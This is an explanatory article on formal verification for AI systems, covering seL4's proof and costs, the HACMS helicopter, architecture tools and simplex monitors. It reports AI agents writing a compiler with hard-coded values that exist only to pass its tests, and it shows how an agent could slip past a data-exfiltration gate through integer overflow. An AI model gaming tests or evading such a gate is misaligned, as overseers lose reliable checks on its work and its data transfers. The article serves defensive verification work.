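# Software tools for the formal design and verification of complex AI systems

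## Formal verification and the parts of an AI system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The proof covers every input and every state within the specification's scope. Engineers have applied the method to flight control, rail control, pacemakers and compilers, usually to the few components where a mistake would do the most harm. Formal verification is part of a larger family of techniques called formal methods. *Formal Methods in Industry* (2024) describes industrial uses of these techniques that range from drafting requirements to monitoring systems after deployment.

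Formal verification has remained rare because it takes so much labour. Proving the correctness of seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C code, took 20 person-years of work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, cites that figure and guesses that a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs. AI systems run on far more code than seL4 contains, and they include trained networks whose behaviour nobody wrote as code. It is not yet clear whether software tools can reduce the labour fast enough to matter for AI systems that keep growing.

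### A small program and its proof

Suppose a company runs an AI agent, meaning a language model that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a compiler, and wants to limit how much data the agent can send to the outside world. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, list a limit of this kind among the properties worth proving. A gate between the agent and the network might look like this:

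```
sent = 0
for each message m:
    if sent + size(m) <= 1000000:
        sent = sent + size(m)
        transmit(m)
```

The specification requires that the gate transmit at most 1,000,000 bytes in total, regardless of the number, sizes, or order of the messages.

The proof uses an invariant, a fact that holds at the start and that every pass through the loop preserves. Here the invariant is that `sent` equals the total number of bytes transmitted and is at most 1,000,000. It holds before the first message because both totals are zero. Assume it holds just before a message of size *s* arrives. If `sent` + *s* is more than 1,000,000, the gate drops the message and nothing changes. Otherwise the gate transmits *s* bytes and adds *s* to `sent`, so the two totals still agree, and the gate has already checked that the new total is within the limit. By induction, the invariant holds after every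 message, which implies the specification.

Tests can cover only a sample of possible inputs, since even ten messages of up to a million bytes each allow about 10^60 sequences of message sizes. Still, tests take little effort and often turn up bugs that nobody was looking for. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, treats testing and proof as complementary, with testing providing confidence and proof providing a guarantee. He also warns that a capable enough AI code generator can overfit any fixed set of tests. His example is a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents wrote in two weeks and that, he reports, contains hard-coded values that serve only to pass the test suite.

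De Moura's further claim that nobody can game a proof is true of the theorem, but a specification can have holes, and the gate's specification has one. The argument above treated numbers as having no upper limit. If a machine stores `sent` in 32 bits, the value wraps round to zero at 4,294,967,296. If the gate has already sent 500,000 bytes and the agent offers a message of 4,294,600,000 bytes, the machine computes the sum as 132,704, which is under the limit, and transmits more than four gigabytes.

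The problem is worse if the engineer specifies only that "the variable `sent` never exceeds 1,000,000". That theorem is true even on the 32-bit machine, although the gate is useless. The fix is to compare `size(m)` with 1,000,000 − `sent`, which cannot wrap around while the invariant holds. An engineer who tried to prove the original specification over a model of 32-bit arithmetic would have had to find this fix, because the induction step fails without it.

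The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* distinguishes four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and physical reality. A gap between any two neighbouring levels can mean that a correct proof fails to guarantee what people want. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) defines program verification as proving a formal property φ against a formal *model* of a program P that runs in an environment E. This definition reflects the same caution, since someone has to write both the property and the model.

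### Who checks the proof

The proof about the gate fits in a paragraph, but proofs about real programs run to hundreds of thousands of lines. People make mistakes in proofs that long, so engineers write them in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq) that checks each step mechanically. The proof checker, or kernel, is the part of the assistant that accepts or rejects the finished proof. Its designers keep it small, at a few thousand lines in the design de Moura recommends. An automated solver, such as Z3, tries to decide a logical question without a hand-written proof. Given the invariant, it would decide the question about the gate immediately.

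De Moura thinks solvers are a poor basis for AI-written proofs. They return only pass or fail, with no intermediate feedback to guide the next attempt, and small changes to a specification or an update to the solver often break working proofs. However, he has a stake in the rival approach, and when a solver succeeds, it requires almost no human labour.

A small checker lets people accept a proof that no human can read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude and published the proof as roughly 17 million lines of Lean. Lean's checker, called the kernel, accepted it. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Kleppmann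 argues that in software, a language model's hallucinated proof does little harm, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what people take it to mean, and no checker can examine all of it. For the gate, it includes the specification, the model of machine arithmetic, the compiler and hardware, the checker, and the assumption that the agent has no other route to the network. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not whether it is the statement somebody intended. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) counts such limits as a merit of formal evidence because a reader can inspect them. That is fair as long as somebody does inspect them, which takes skilled labour when the list of assumptions is long.

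### Three things one might verify

An AI system has three parts that require different proofs. The surrounding software is the ordinary code the system depends on, including operating systems, cryptography, access control, and gates like the one above. The execution code trains or runs the neural network. It includes tensor libraries, which do arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, and GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out that arithmetic on graphics chips (unrelated to operating-system kernels or proof kernels). Learned behaviour is what the trained network does with its inputs. The parameters set during training determine this behaviour.

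In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) distinguished three tasks. They thought it feasible to build AI systems on verified foundations such as seL4. They considered it a further problem to prove that software correctly implements a given learning algorithm, and a still harder one to be confident that the agent will learn to do what its designers want.

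The parts differ first in how easy they are to specify. The specification for surrounding software is sometimes one line long. De Moura describes a theorem that, in essence, compressing any data under a gigabyte into the zlib format and then decompressing it returns the original. For execution code, a textbook formula, such as the one for matrix multiplication, supplies most of the specification, though rounding complicates it. Learned behaviour usually cannot be fully specified. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) remarks that if people could write a full specification, they probably would not need the network. People therefore verify only some properties of trained networks, for instance that a network does not use sensitive features when it assigns credit.

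A proof about one part of an AI system does not carry over to the others, because a theorem covers only the objects in its statement. The gate theorem covers all possible messages, so it holds whatever the agent has learned. For the same reason, it applies equally to a harmless report and a file of stolen passwords, if both fit in a million bytes. Similarly, a proof that a GPU kernel multiplies matrices correctly holds for every matrix, including the parameters of a network that deceives its users.

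A property proved of a trained network, treated as a function on real numbers, may also fail to hold when the system runs. A faulty GPU kernel may compute a different function, or an intruder who gets past the access control may replace the parameters, so that the proof no longer applies to the network in use.

Engineers can combine proofs when the conclusion of one supplies an assumption of the next. Russell and colleagues give the general form of a verification theorem as "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ", and a proof about the access control could establish part of φ for a proof about the network. People disagree about how much the combined proofs guarantee. De Moura holds that when components carry proofs against a shared specification, the whole is correct by construction. Anjana Rajan, who runs the company Atalanta, argues in a keynote abstract for the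 seL4 Summit (2026) that a system may stay unpredictable even when every component behaves exactly as proven. Both can be right, because De Moura's claim holds for whatever the shared specification expresses and Rajan's concerns what it leaves out, which in an AI system includes most of the learned behaviour.

Gekker and colleagues respond by working outside the model. Their agenda, which draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance but does not include it among the ten most cost-effective priorities. They say verified software has historically been "extremely labor-intensive" and expect AI coding agents to lower the cost.

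### What Klein asked for in 2014

In the early 2010s the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, began asking how to obtain high assurance for such systems. In MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), its director, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote that formal methods suited logic-based programs whose workings people could read, but that many of the most capable AI techniques, including neural networks, were opaque. Formal methods were also slow and expensive. Muehlhauser quoted a 1995 paper on the CICS project, a well-known industrial success in which engineers had applied formal methods to only about a tenth of the system.

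One approach was to verify only a small part of the system. In a January 2014 conversation transcribed by MIRI (2014), Muehlhauser imagined an agent with a small, rigorously verified core, surrounded by whatever methods work for vision and motor control. The model for this approach was seL4. On 11 February 2014, MIRI published an interview with Gerwin Klein, who had led the seL4 proof at the Australian research centre NICTA.

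Muehlhauser asked Klein for promising next steps, over a decade or so, towards high-assurance AI. Klein began by saying that "we're still struggling to build simpler systems properly". In the MIRI interview Klein then named verified control and sensing algorithms and verified operating systems, along with the tools to build them:

- high-level design tools, which let engineers reason from a system's architecture;
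- stronger verification tools in general;
- synthesis, in which a tool generates code from a specification and produces the matching proof automatically.

Klein's example of a device with a trusted log that no other component may overwrite shows what the design tools are for. In an undivided system, one would have to prove that every component that can write files does not overwrite the log, or else verify the access control of a complex file system. Klein would instead put a small filter in front of the file system to block other components' writes to the log. The filter is easy to prove correct. One must also show that the architecture routes every write through it, which a verified kernel can enforce.

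Another way to try to reduce the cost is synthesis, in which a tool derives the code from its specification. Kathleen Fisher, who then managed a verification programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, told MIRI that existing code is so hard to verify because the invariants often exist only in the programmer's head, and whoever comes later may need a very long time to rediscover them. With synthesis, the reasons for each line are already available. Klein reported some initial success and thought that using the approach at a larger scale could make high-assurance systems dramatically cheaper.

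Klein also said that nobody can verify the safety of a system that can behave in truly unexpected ways, because nobody knows what it will do. Taken strictly, this seems too strong, since the repaired gate enforces its limit however strangely the agent behaves, but it does apply to properties of the behaviour itself. In August 2014 MIRI published a list of possible research directions that included much the same tools as Klein's, along with easier interfaces and larger libraries of verified code. Its own researchers worked mostly on what to require of an advanced AI, and gave that priority over building on existing verification methods. MIRI also warned that even a formal proof about an advanced AI would be only especially strong probabilistic evidence.

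### Four kinds of tool

De Moura's slides, *Machine-Checked Proofs and the Rise of Formal Methods in Mathematics*, divide formal methods into specification, design and verification. Verification has two parts, because one program can search for a proof while another, much smaller program checks it. This gives four kinds of tool, which save different kinds of work.

Design tools help engineers divide a system into components and control how those components communicate, as with Klein's log filter. The tools reduce how much anyone has to prove.

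Specification tools help people state what they want and check whether they have stated it. As a shortcut, De Moura suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct and using it as the specification for a fast one. Gekker and colleagues propose languages in which an operator declares rules, such as that agent A may communicate with agent B but not with agent C, and a verified program works out the network settings. Language models can also translate between formal statements and plain English, though Kleppmann notes that subtleties may be lost.

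Proof tools, which find proofs, include automated solvers, the search procedures inside proof assistants and, more recently, language models. Klein's synthesis also belongs in this group because it saves the work of proving. Most of the new money and effort goes into these tools. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports that the startup &Truth and others are building AI systems meant to verify in hours or days what takes experts years. Someone must still write the specification first, and Kleppmann expects that to become the next bottleneck.

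Checking tools decide whether a finished proof is acceptable. They are the kernels and the programs around them that compare a submitted theorem with the one requested or run a proof through several kernels. Without these tools, nobody could safely use a proof from an untrusted author, though they don't make proofs easier to find. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends its strictest checks for them. Klein's 2014 list had no separate entry for checking tools or specification tools, at a time when the people who wrote proofs were mostly the people who wanted them to be right.

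## The seL4 operating-system kernel: what a proof by hand costs

An operating-system kernel is the code that runs with full control of a computer's hardware, so a single bug in it can do arbitrary damage. seL4 is a microkernel, which means it contains only what cannot work outside the kernel: threads and scheduling, virtual memory, interrupts, message passing between programs, and access control. Device drivers, file systems and network code run on top of it as ordinary programs. A program can use an object, such as a region of memory or a channel to another program, only if it holds a capability, a token that identifies the object and grants rights to it. Klein told MIRI that Linux has a few million lines of code, hundreds of times as many as seL4.

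The proof about the gate relies on the assumption that the agent has no other route to the network. A kernel that enforces access control correctly can guarantee this, so the effort needed to verify such a kernel is a sensible place to start.

Gernot Heiser, Kevin Elphinstone and Gerwin Klein began the project in 2004, aiming for a kernel at most 10% slower than the fastest of the time. According to seL4's *History*, the team tracked its progress by counting "sorries". In Isabelle, the team's proof assistant, a user can write `sorry` in place of a proof and carry on as if the theorem held. The team stated hundreds of theorems this way so that several people could work on them in parallel, and removed the last `sorry` on 29 July 2009.

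### Three descriptions of one kernel

The 2009 theorem connects an abstract specification, an executable specification and the C code. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) illustrates how these three differ with the scheduler, which decides which thread runs next.

The abstract specification describes what the kernel does but not how. Its scheduler picks any runnable thread or the idle thread, and it has no priorities or queues.

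The executable specification settles the choice by searching the queues from highest to lowest priority and switching to the first runnable thread. The kernel's developers wrote this version as a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, and ran real programs on it in a simulator. A tool then translated it into Isabelle.

The C code does the same job with pointers and arrays. The developers wrote it by hand, partly because Haskell needs supporting software much bigger than the kernel, and partly because an automatic translation would have taken away most of their chances to optimise.

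A detailed description refines a more abstract one if the abstract one allows everything that the detailed one can do. To prove refinement, the team defined when a concrete state matches an abstract one. For example, a tree in the abstract specification corresponds to a doubly linked list in the executable one. They then showed for every operation that if the states match and the concrete kernel takes a step, the abstract kernel can take a step after which the states match again. This is the same kind of induction as in the proof about the gate, but it follows two programs side by side.

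The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one (the design proof) and that the C code refines the executable specification (the C proof). Since refinement is transitive, the C code refines the abstract specification.

The model lets user programs make arbitrary changes to any memory they can access, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. The 2010 article *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* lists some consequences of the theorem. If the assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel or inject code into it, none of the kernel's buffers overflow, and every system call finishes.

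Testing and early use had found 16 bugs in the C code before the C proof began in earnest, and the proof exposed another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification, or code that someone had forgotten to update, though many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The design proof had already exposed the deeper errors in the algorithms.

### From C to machine code, and what remained assumed

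Processors run machine code, so in 2009 the theorem still depended on the compiler. The team first tried CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof, but the verified kernel crashed. Its linker scripts, which govern how the compiled pieces fit together, relied on behavior of the usual compiler, GCC, that the C standard does not guarantee. That was easy to fix, but a harder problem was that CompCert's theorem seemed to apply only to code that obeys the C standard, which kernel programmers deliberately break in places.

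They therefore compared GCC's output with the C code. A tool translated the machine code of each function into logic, using a model of the ARM processor that researchers had tested extensively against real chips. Two automated solvers, Z3 and Sonolar, then checked that the machine code did only what the C function allowed. At a modest level of compiler optimisation, the check succeeded for every function in the original proof except those that operate the hardware directly. At the level normally used for seL4, it had succeeded for 214 of 266 functions by 2014. Anyone relying on the result must still trust the comparison tool and the solvers, but this is much less to trust than a whole compiler.

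The team still assumed that the hardware works, and that 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of C that start the machine are correct. They relied on ordinary testing for the operations that clear the processor's caches. The model leaves out time, so the proof does not rule out an attacker who learns secrets by measuring how long operations take. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists timing channels and multicore processors as work still under way. The team wrote in the 2010 article that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation", and that anyone looking for a weakness has to look in the assumptions and the specification.

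### Twenty person-years, not twenty years

The team spread the 20 person-years of labour over four calendar years, according to Klein, Andronick and colleagues in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*. The 20 person-years may be easy to mistake for twenty calendar years because *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) describes the effort as nearing two decades, a figure that includes everything the team has proved and repaired since 2009.

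Another common figure is 25 person-years, which Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives for the whole project up to 2009, including design, documentation, programming, proof, and new research and tools. It has also caused confusion. A 2012 article reported that verified software costs 25 times as much as untested software. Toby Murray (2015), a member of the team, suggested on the seL4 mailing list that the article's author had probably based this on the 25 person-years, and recommended the 2014 journal paper as the authority. That paper breaks the work down as follows.

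| Work up to the 2009 theorem | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel, including the Haskell prototype | 2.2 |
| General proof tools, frameworks and libraries | 9 |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| Design proof | 8 |
| C proof | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

These are all conservative estimates, because the team began tracking its time rigorously only later. The total is close to 25, so the two figures hardly conflict.

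In 2009 the proof had 200,000 lines, or 23 for each of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. It took 20 person-years, which at about 220 working days a year is half a day per line of C, the figure Kleppmann gives. These ratios are rough because the 200,000 lines include general libraries and 1,200 of the lines of C have no proof. The design proof and the C proof alone took 11 person-years for 7,500 lines of C, or about a third of a day per line.

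### Dearer than what?

Klein and colleagues put the cost of seL4 at $362 per line of code. In *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on his blog microkerneldude, Heiser rounds this to less than $400 and says it excludes one-off investment in tools and libraries. But the $362 in the journal paper covers all 22.7 person-years of work, including 9 spent on tools. Without those 9, the cost would be about $220 per line.

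Heiser compares seL4 with Pistachio, an earlier microkernel developed in a similar university setting without a proof. He estimates that seL4 cost two to three times as much per line, while the slides *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) put Pistachio at $100 per line, which makes seL4 nearly four times as expensive. Green Hills, a company, estimated about $1,000 per line for a high-assurance microkernel. An industry rule of thumb gives the same price for software at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security certification. (The team's 2009 paper said $10,000, which the team later corrected as a typo.) The Green Hills figure includes the cost of certification and seL4's does not, so the real gap is smaller than it looks.

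The team has said both that verified software costs twice as much as ordinary software and that it costs five times as much. Both figures start from an estimate, based on the kernel's line count, that a conventional team would have needed 4 person-years. Five is the better guide to what happened, since the actual effort was 22.7 person-years, between five and six times the estimate. The factor of two is a forecast, based on the team's belief that a second kernel of this kind would take 8 person-years in all with the tools already built.

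Heiser argues that the remaining gap can close, starting from the fact that people wrote almost the whole proof by hand. Programmers can write code that needs less proof, or a tool can produce the proof. His group's programming language, Cogent, attempts both. It rules out many errors that the team had to exclude by hand in C. Its compiler produces C along with a proof that the C is faithful to the Cogent program, so people only have to write roughly the equivalent of the design proof.

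The group tried this on two operations of a file system, totalling 500 lines of Cogent, and the labour fell from 1.4 person-years per thousand lines to 0.6. Heiser warned against reading too much into such small pieces of code. A file system is also more modular than a kernel, which explains some of the saving. The Cogent file systems used about twice as much processor time as hand-written C. Heiser also pointed out that verified code saves money later because nobody has to hunt for bugs in it, and that the cost given for Pistachio does not include finding its bugs.

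In 2016 Heiser expected the gap to disappear in a few years. Heiser (2026) describes the breadth and depth of seL4's verification as still unrivalled. This reflects well on the kernel, but it also suggests that few others have been able to afford such proofs. Some now hope that language models can write the proofs, and *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang et al., 2026) applies them to seL4 itself.

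### Where the labour went

About 80% of the work on the design proof went into invariants, which took more than 6 of the 11 person-years spent on seL4's own proofs. seL4 needed over 150 invariants, compared with the gate's single invariant about one variable, and many of them concern data that code all over the kernel can reach. For example, if the scheduler keeps its threads in a doubly linked list, one has to show both that the scheduler's own functions keep the links in order and that no other code in the kernel damages them.

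The costliest invariants were those that justify shortcuts. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must be sure that nothing still refers to an object in that block. Instead of searching all of memory, the kernel keeps a tree of which capability came from which, and checks only whether the block's own capability has any descendants. In simplified form, the shortcut is safe because of these invariants:

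- If an object holds references to other objects, a capability for it exists somewhere.
- Every capability for an object inside the block descends from the block's capability.
- If object *x* refers to object *y*, then *y* holds a reference that leads back to *x*.

If the block's capability has no descendants, there is no capability for any object in the block, so none of those objects holds a reference. Any object that is referred to must hold a reference leading back, so nothing refers to these objects and the kernel can reuse the memory. The kernel checks for descendants with a simple comparison of pointers. To rely on this check, the team had to prove that every kernel operation preserves all the properties this argument depends on.

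A microkernel is especially hard to verify because its designers have moved everything separable out of it, and what remains is tightly connected. Klein told MIRI that the seL4 team could at first make little use of abstraction for this reason. A UCLA team that tried to verify a Unix kernel in the 1970s had the same difficulty and also concluded that invariants accounted for most of the work.

### Repairing the proof

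Proof work continues after the kernel is first verified, because any change to the code can break the proof. The effort needed to repair it depends less on the size of the change than on how many invariants the change disturbs. Small optimisations usually take little effort. When the team added a system call that bundles a few existing ones, the code took a day and the proof about a week. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several months of design and programming, and another 1.5 to 2 person-years of verification.

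The worst case came from a change to less than 5% of the code, which added reply capabilities. A reply capability lets the receiver of a message answer it once, and then disappears. Until then, the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only under careful constraints. Doing so on the fly broke invariants that much of the proof relied on. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, 17% of the original proof effort.

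The effort of proof affects what the developers are willing to change. They try new ideas in an unverified branch and move them into the main kernel only after discussing them with the proof team. In 2014 they also accepted delays in responding to interrupts that were about ten times longer than seemed achievable, because shorter delays would have required more invariants that were hard to prove. However, a program rechecks all the proofs after every change, so the team knows at once which parts need repair. The proofs have grown to nearly a million lines as the team has added theorems and support for new types of processor.

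### Predicting the effort

*Provably Trustworthy Systems* summarises three studies of the seL4 records that can help a manager estimate the price of a proof before commissioning it. Across the kernel's system calls, the length of the formal specification rose in proportion to the length of the C code. Labour rose in proportion to the length of the proof, but the length of a proof rose with the square of the size of the statement being proved. The researchers measured that size by counting the distinct definitions the statement involves.

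These results suggest that proof effort grows with the square of the size of the specification, and so of the code. If that held well beyond seL4, a kernel ten times as large would need 1,100 person-years of proof, while ten separate programs of seL4's size would need 110 in total, provided each could be verified alone. Verifying large systems by hand would therefore depend on dividing them into such parts.

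The researchers do not claim to have a working forecast. The three studies measured different things, so combining them is partly guesswork. In most cases the square law fits well only after discarding the definitions that a proof did not use, and nobody knows for certain which those are until the proof exists. In a wider study of about 200 collections of Isabelle proofs, the law held for only about 50, though software verification was well represented among those. Some statements are also short but hard to prove, such as Fermat's Last Theorem.

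### Designing for proof

seL4's developers made the proof cheaper by writing the kernel with the proof in mind. Most system calls first check their arguments without changing anything and then carry out the operation, which by that point cannot fail, so nobody has to reason about half-finished operations. Interrupts stay off except at a few chosen points. The C code avoids `goto` and calls through function pointers, and never takes the address of a local variable.

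The team also kept changing the kernel while working on the proof. The design proof led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half to fix errors and the rest to make the proof easier. Klein and colleagues considered the freedom to make these changes essential to finishing on time.

Much of this freedom is gone when the code already exists. Klein told MIRI that verifying such code is possible but costs significantly more, and that a serious flaw may come to light too late to redesign anything. Researchers in the Verisoft XT project set out to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V, a commercial program that runs several operating systems on one machine. They eventually gave up on the full proof and demonstrated some of their techniques on a small idealised version instead. This failure fits Klein's account but doesn't prove it, and Hyper-V is also hard to verify for other reasons, such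 as its use of several processor cores. Most of the software around today's AI systems was not designed for proof either.

For seL4, the most striking reduction in effort came after the main proof was finished. The team proved integrity, meaning that a program cannot change data without authorisation, for the abstract specification alone. The property carries over to the C code because the code does only what the specification allows. The proof took 7.4 person-months. Klein reckoned this was 20 times less than the original code verification, which roughly agrees with the 11 person-years in the journal paper. The team estimated that proving integrity directly on the C code would have taken about ten times as much effort.

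Confidentiality, which means that a program cannot read data without authorisation, did not carry over so easily. The scheduler in the abstract specification may pick any runnable thread. A scheduler whose choice depended on a secret would still satisfy that specification, but it would leak the secret to anyone who could see which thread ran. The team had to remove such free choices from the specification and repair the existing proofs before they could prove confidentiality. All of this took nearly 41 person-months, under a third of the effort spent on the original kernel proofs. It gave seL4 the isolation guarantees that engineers later relied on to protect an unmanned helicopter from hackers.

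## The HACMS helicopter: design tools that reduce what must be proved

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot, became a test vehicle for High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Kathleen Fisher managed this DARPA programme, which aimed to build vehicle software free of the bugs that hackers exploit. The programme initially assumed that attackers had no physical access to the vehicle but knew everything about it, including its source code, and that the hardware worked correctly (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*).

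The helicopter has a flight computer, which keeps it in the air, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and runs equipment such as a camera. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues put the original mission software at 87,000 lines of C++, excluding the underlying Linux system. That is ten times the size of seL4 and far too much for a full proof by hand in the four and a half years HACMS lasted.

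DARPA hired a Red Team of professional penetration testers to attack the original helicopter. Within an hour, they broke in through configuration and memory errors in third-party components. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, they could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they chose.

### Dividing the software

Boeing's own engineers did most of the rebuilding. They began by running the whole mission software, including Linux, in a virtual machine (a software imitation of a computer) on seL4. This let them divide the software among several isolated compartments with narrow channels between them. The first step added no security by itself, because an intruder could still control everything inside the single virtual machine. The engineers then rewrote the critical parts, such as cryptography and communication with the ground, to run directly on seL4, and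 left the camera software in a Linux virtual machine.

One goal was that only authenticated commands from the ground should reach the flight computer. In a simplified version of the design, every command must pass through a cryptographic component, which checks and decrypts incoming messages and is the only component with the keys. Bugs in the radio software then don't defeat the goal, because an intruder who takes over that software can alter or inject packets but cannot forge a command without the keys. Someone who takes over the camera's Linux system can at worst send false data to the mission manager, which checks what it receives. So the goal depends on the kernel, its configuration, and the cryptographic component, and Linux needs no proof.

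The team did not prove all the critical components correct. They wrote many of them in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors such as buffer overflows but does not guarantee that a program does what it is meant to do. The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a proof like seL4's. The team accepted this because the mission computer shielded the flight computer from the outside world.

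*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* concludes that engineers can now develop such systems for less than the cost of traditional testing. This applies only where the architecture enforces the security property, and engineers may still have to do a lot of ordinary programming. The team rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines of code for the small quadcopter it secured before the helicopter, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. Existing software does not always need rewriting. Collins Aerospace (2025) describes isolating virtual machines on seL4 without changing the existing source code.

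### What the attackers could do

The Red Team had six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter and failed. DARPA then gave the team control of the camera's virtual machine, as if they had already broken into it, but they could not break out of it. In February 2017 the team repeated the test in flight. Malicious camera software tried to change the helicopter's route and take it into simulated forbidden airspace, and a virus on a USB device tried to spread from the data-logging software. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the helicopter's safe operation.

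Gernot Heiser (2021) reported on the seL4 mailing list that hackers at the DEF CON conference also failed to break into the quadcopter in August 2021. DARPA (2025) wrote that nobody had yet hacked the system. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that failed attacks cannot prove a system secure, but such attacks do test the assumptions that the proofs leave open. The contrast with the original helicopter is also hard to dismiss, because the same Red Team had easily broken into that one.

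The team excluded radio jamming from the start because nobody can prevent it. They also allowed an authorised operator to give any command, even one that destroys the aircraft, because a military user might have a reason to destroy it. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that HACMS therefore did not deal with commands that look harmless but make the aircraft fail. If a learned program took the operator's place and issued such a command, the command would carry the right credentials and the isolation would let it through.

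### From a diagram to a running system

The argument about the helicopter uses a diagram of boxes and arrows, but seL4 works with kernel objects and capabilities. A running system of this size contains tens of thousands of them, and a mistake in setting them up could open a channel that the diagram does not show.

An architecture description tool closes this gap. With CAmkES, the tool made for seL4, a designer declares the components and the permitted connections: function calls from one component to another, shared memory, or signals. From this description CAmkES generates

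- the connecting code, which for a function call packs the arguments into a message and unpacks them on the other side;
- a list of every kernel object and capability that the system needs at the start;
- proofs in Isabelle that the code and the list match the description.

To check the list, the tool groups the kernel objects by component. It draws an arrow from one component to another wherever a capability gives the first authority over the second, and proves that these arrows match the designer's. The security theorems about seL4 then guarantee that no component gains more authority than the arrows allow. Engineers can therefore reason about the diagram and ignore the thousands of objects it summarizes.

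The chain of proof still had gaps. The proofs about connecting code covered only function calls. For the program that sets up the objects, the proof covered a model rather than the code itself. The last step, from the diagram to the security of the whole vehicle, remained an informal argument.

For the helicopter, the team described the architecture in AADL, a language that also covers hardware and timing, and generated the software image from this description with a mostly unverified tool. Another tool, AGREE, analyzes the components' behavior using contracts, which state what each component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees in return. AGREE uses automated solvers to prove that the system's contract follows from those of its components, or else produces a scenario in which the system's contract fails. Cofer and colleagues used it to check that the helicopter obeys a ground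 station only within that station's level of authority. For example, a station might be allowed to point the camera but not to change the route. AGREE assumes that the lowest-level components satisfy their contracts, so engineers have to establish this by other means, such as testing.

An earlier example suggests how little effort it can take to reason about an architecture. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* describes a device that connects a terminal to either of two secret networks and must never let information pass between them. Each connection runs through a Linux system of about a million lines of code. A 2,000-line manager deletes that system and starts a fresh one whenever the user switches networks. Proving in Isabelle that the design keeps the networks apart took three to four weeks, even though the proof assumed that the Linux systems would use every means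 available to them to leak data. However, the proof used a simplified model of the manager, whose C code remained unverified.

### The log filter worked through

Klein's filter for a trusted log, mentioned earlier, shows what such a design still leaves to prove. He told MIRI that the logging component should also touch only its own files, and should write but never read. The filter deals only with the other components:

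```
for each request r from any component except the logger:
    if r could change the log:
        refuse r
    else:
        pass r to the file system
```

The first part of the proof must establish from the architecture that only the logger and the filter have a channel to the file system, and that only the file system has a channel to the disk. The second part must establish from the filter's code that the filter never passes on a request that could change the log. Together these imply that no component except the logger can get the file system to change the log. The proof does not depend on what the remaining components do, so adding another one requires no new proof about its code.

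The condition "could change the log" must be defined carefully, because a file may have several names, and a component could also destroy the log by renaming another file over it or deleting its directory. Whoever specifies the filter must know every way a request can affect a file. The filter also cannot prevent a bug in the file system from damaging the log while the file system handles a harmless request. Ruling that out would require verifying the file system or storing the log separately.

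### A simple controller behind a complex one

The filter can check each request on its own, but whether a steering command is safe depends on the vehicle's position and speed. The simplex architecture takes these into account, and Klein told MIRI that HACMS was investigating it for autonomous vehicles. A complex controller normally runs the vehicle, with a simple, verified one on standby. If the vehicle is about to leave its safe limits, the simple controller takes over and, for instance, flies it home or lands it.

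A state is recoverable if the simple controller, taking over in that state, would keep the vehicle safe from then on. At each step, a monitor computes every state the vehicle could reach before the next step under the complex controller's command. It allows the command only if all those states are recoverable, and otherwise hands control to the simple controller. If the vehicle starts in a recoverable state, then by induction it stays in one, just as the gate's total stays under its limit.

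If a rover drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake or accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres to stop. But if the monitor checks ten times a second, the rover could accelerate until the next check, cover 0.205 metres and then need 2.205 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore intervene if the wall is less than 2.41 metres away.

None of this requires assumptions about the complex controller, which may be a neural network that nobody understands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that the safe controller can be less capable than the learned one, which keeps the part to be verified small. Simplex also handles cases where the network's output arrives too late. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) ran the neural controller under Linux, where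 delays vary a lot, and isolated the monitor and the backup controller from it.

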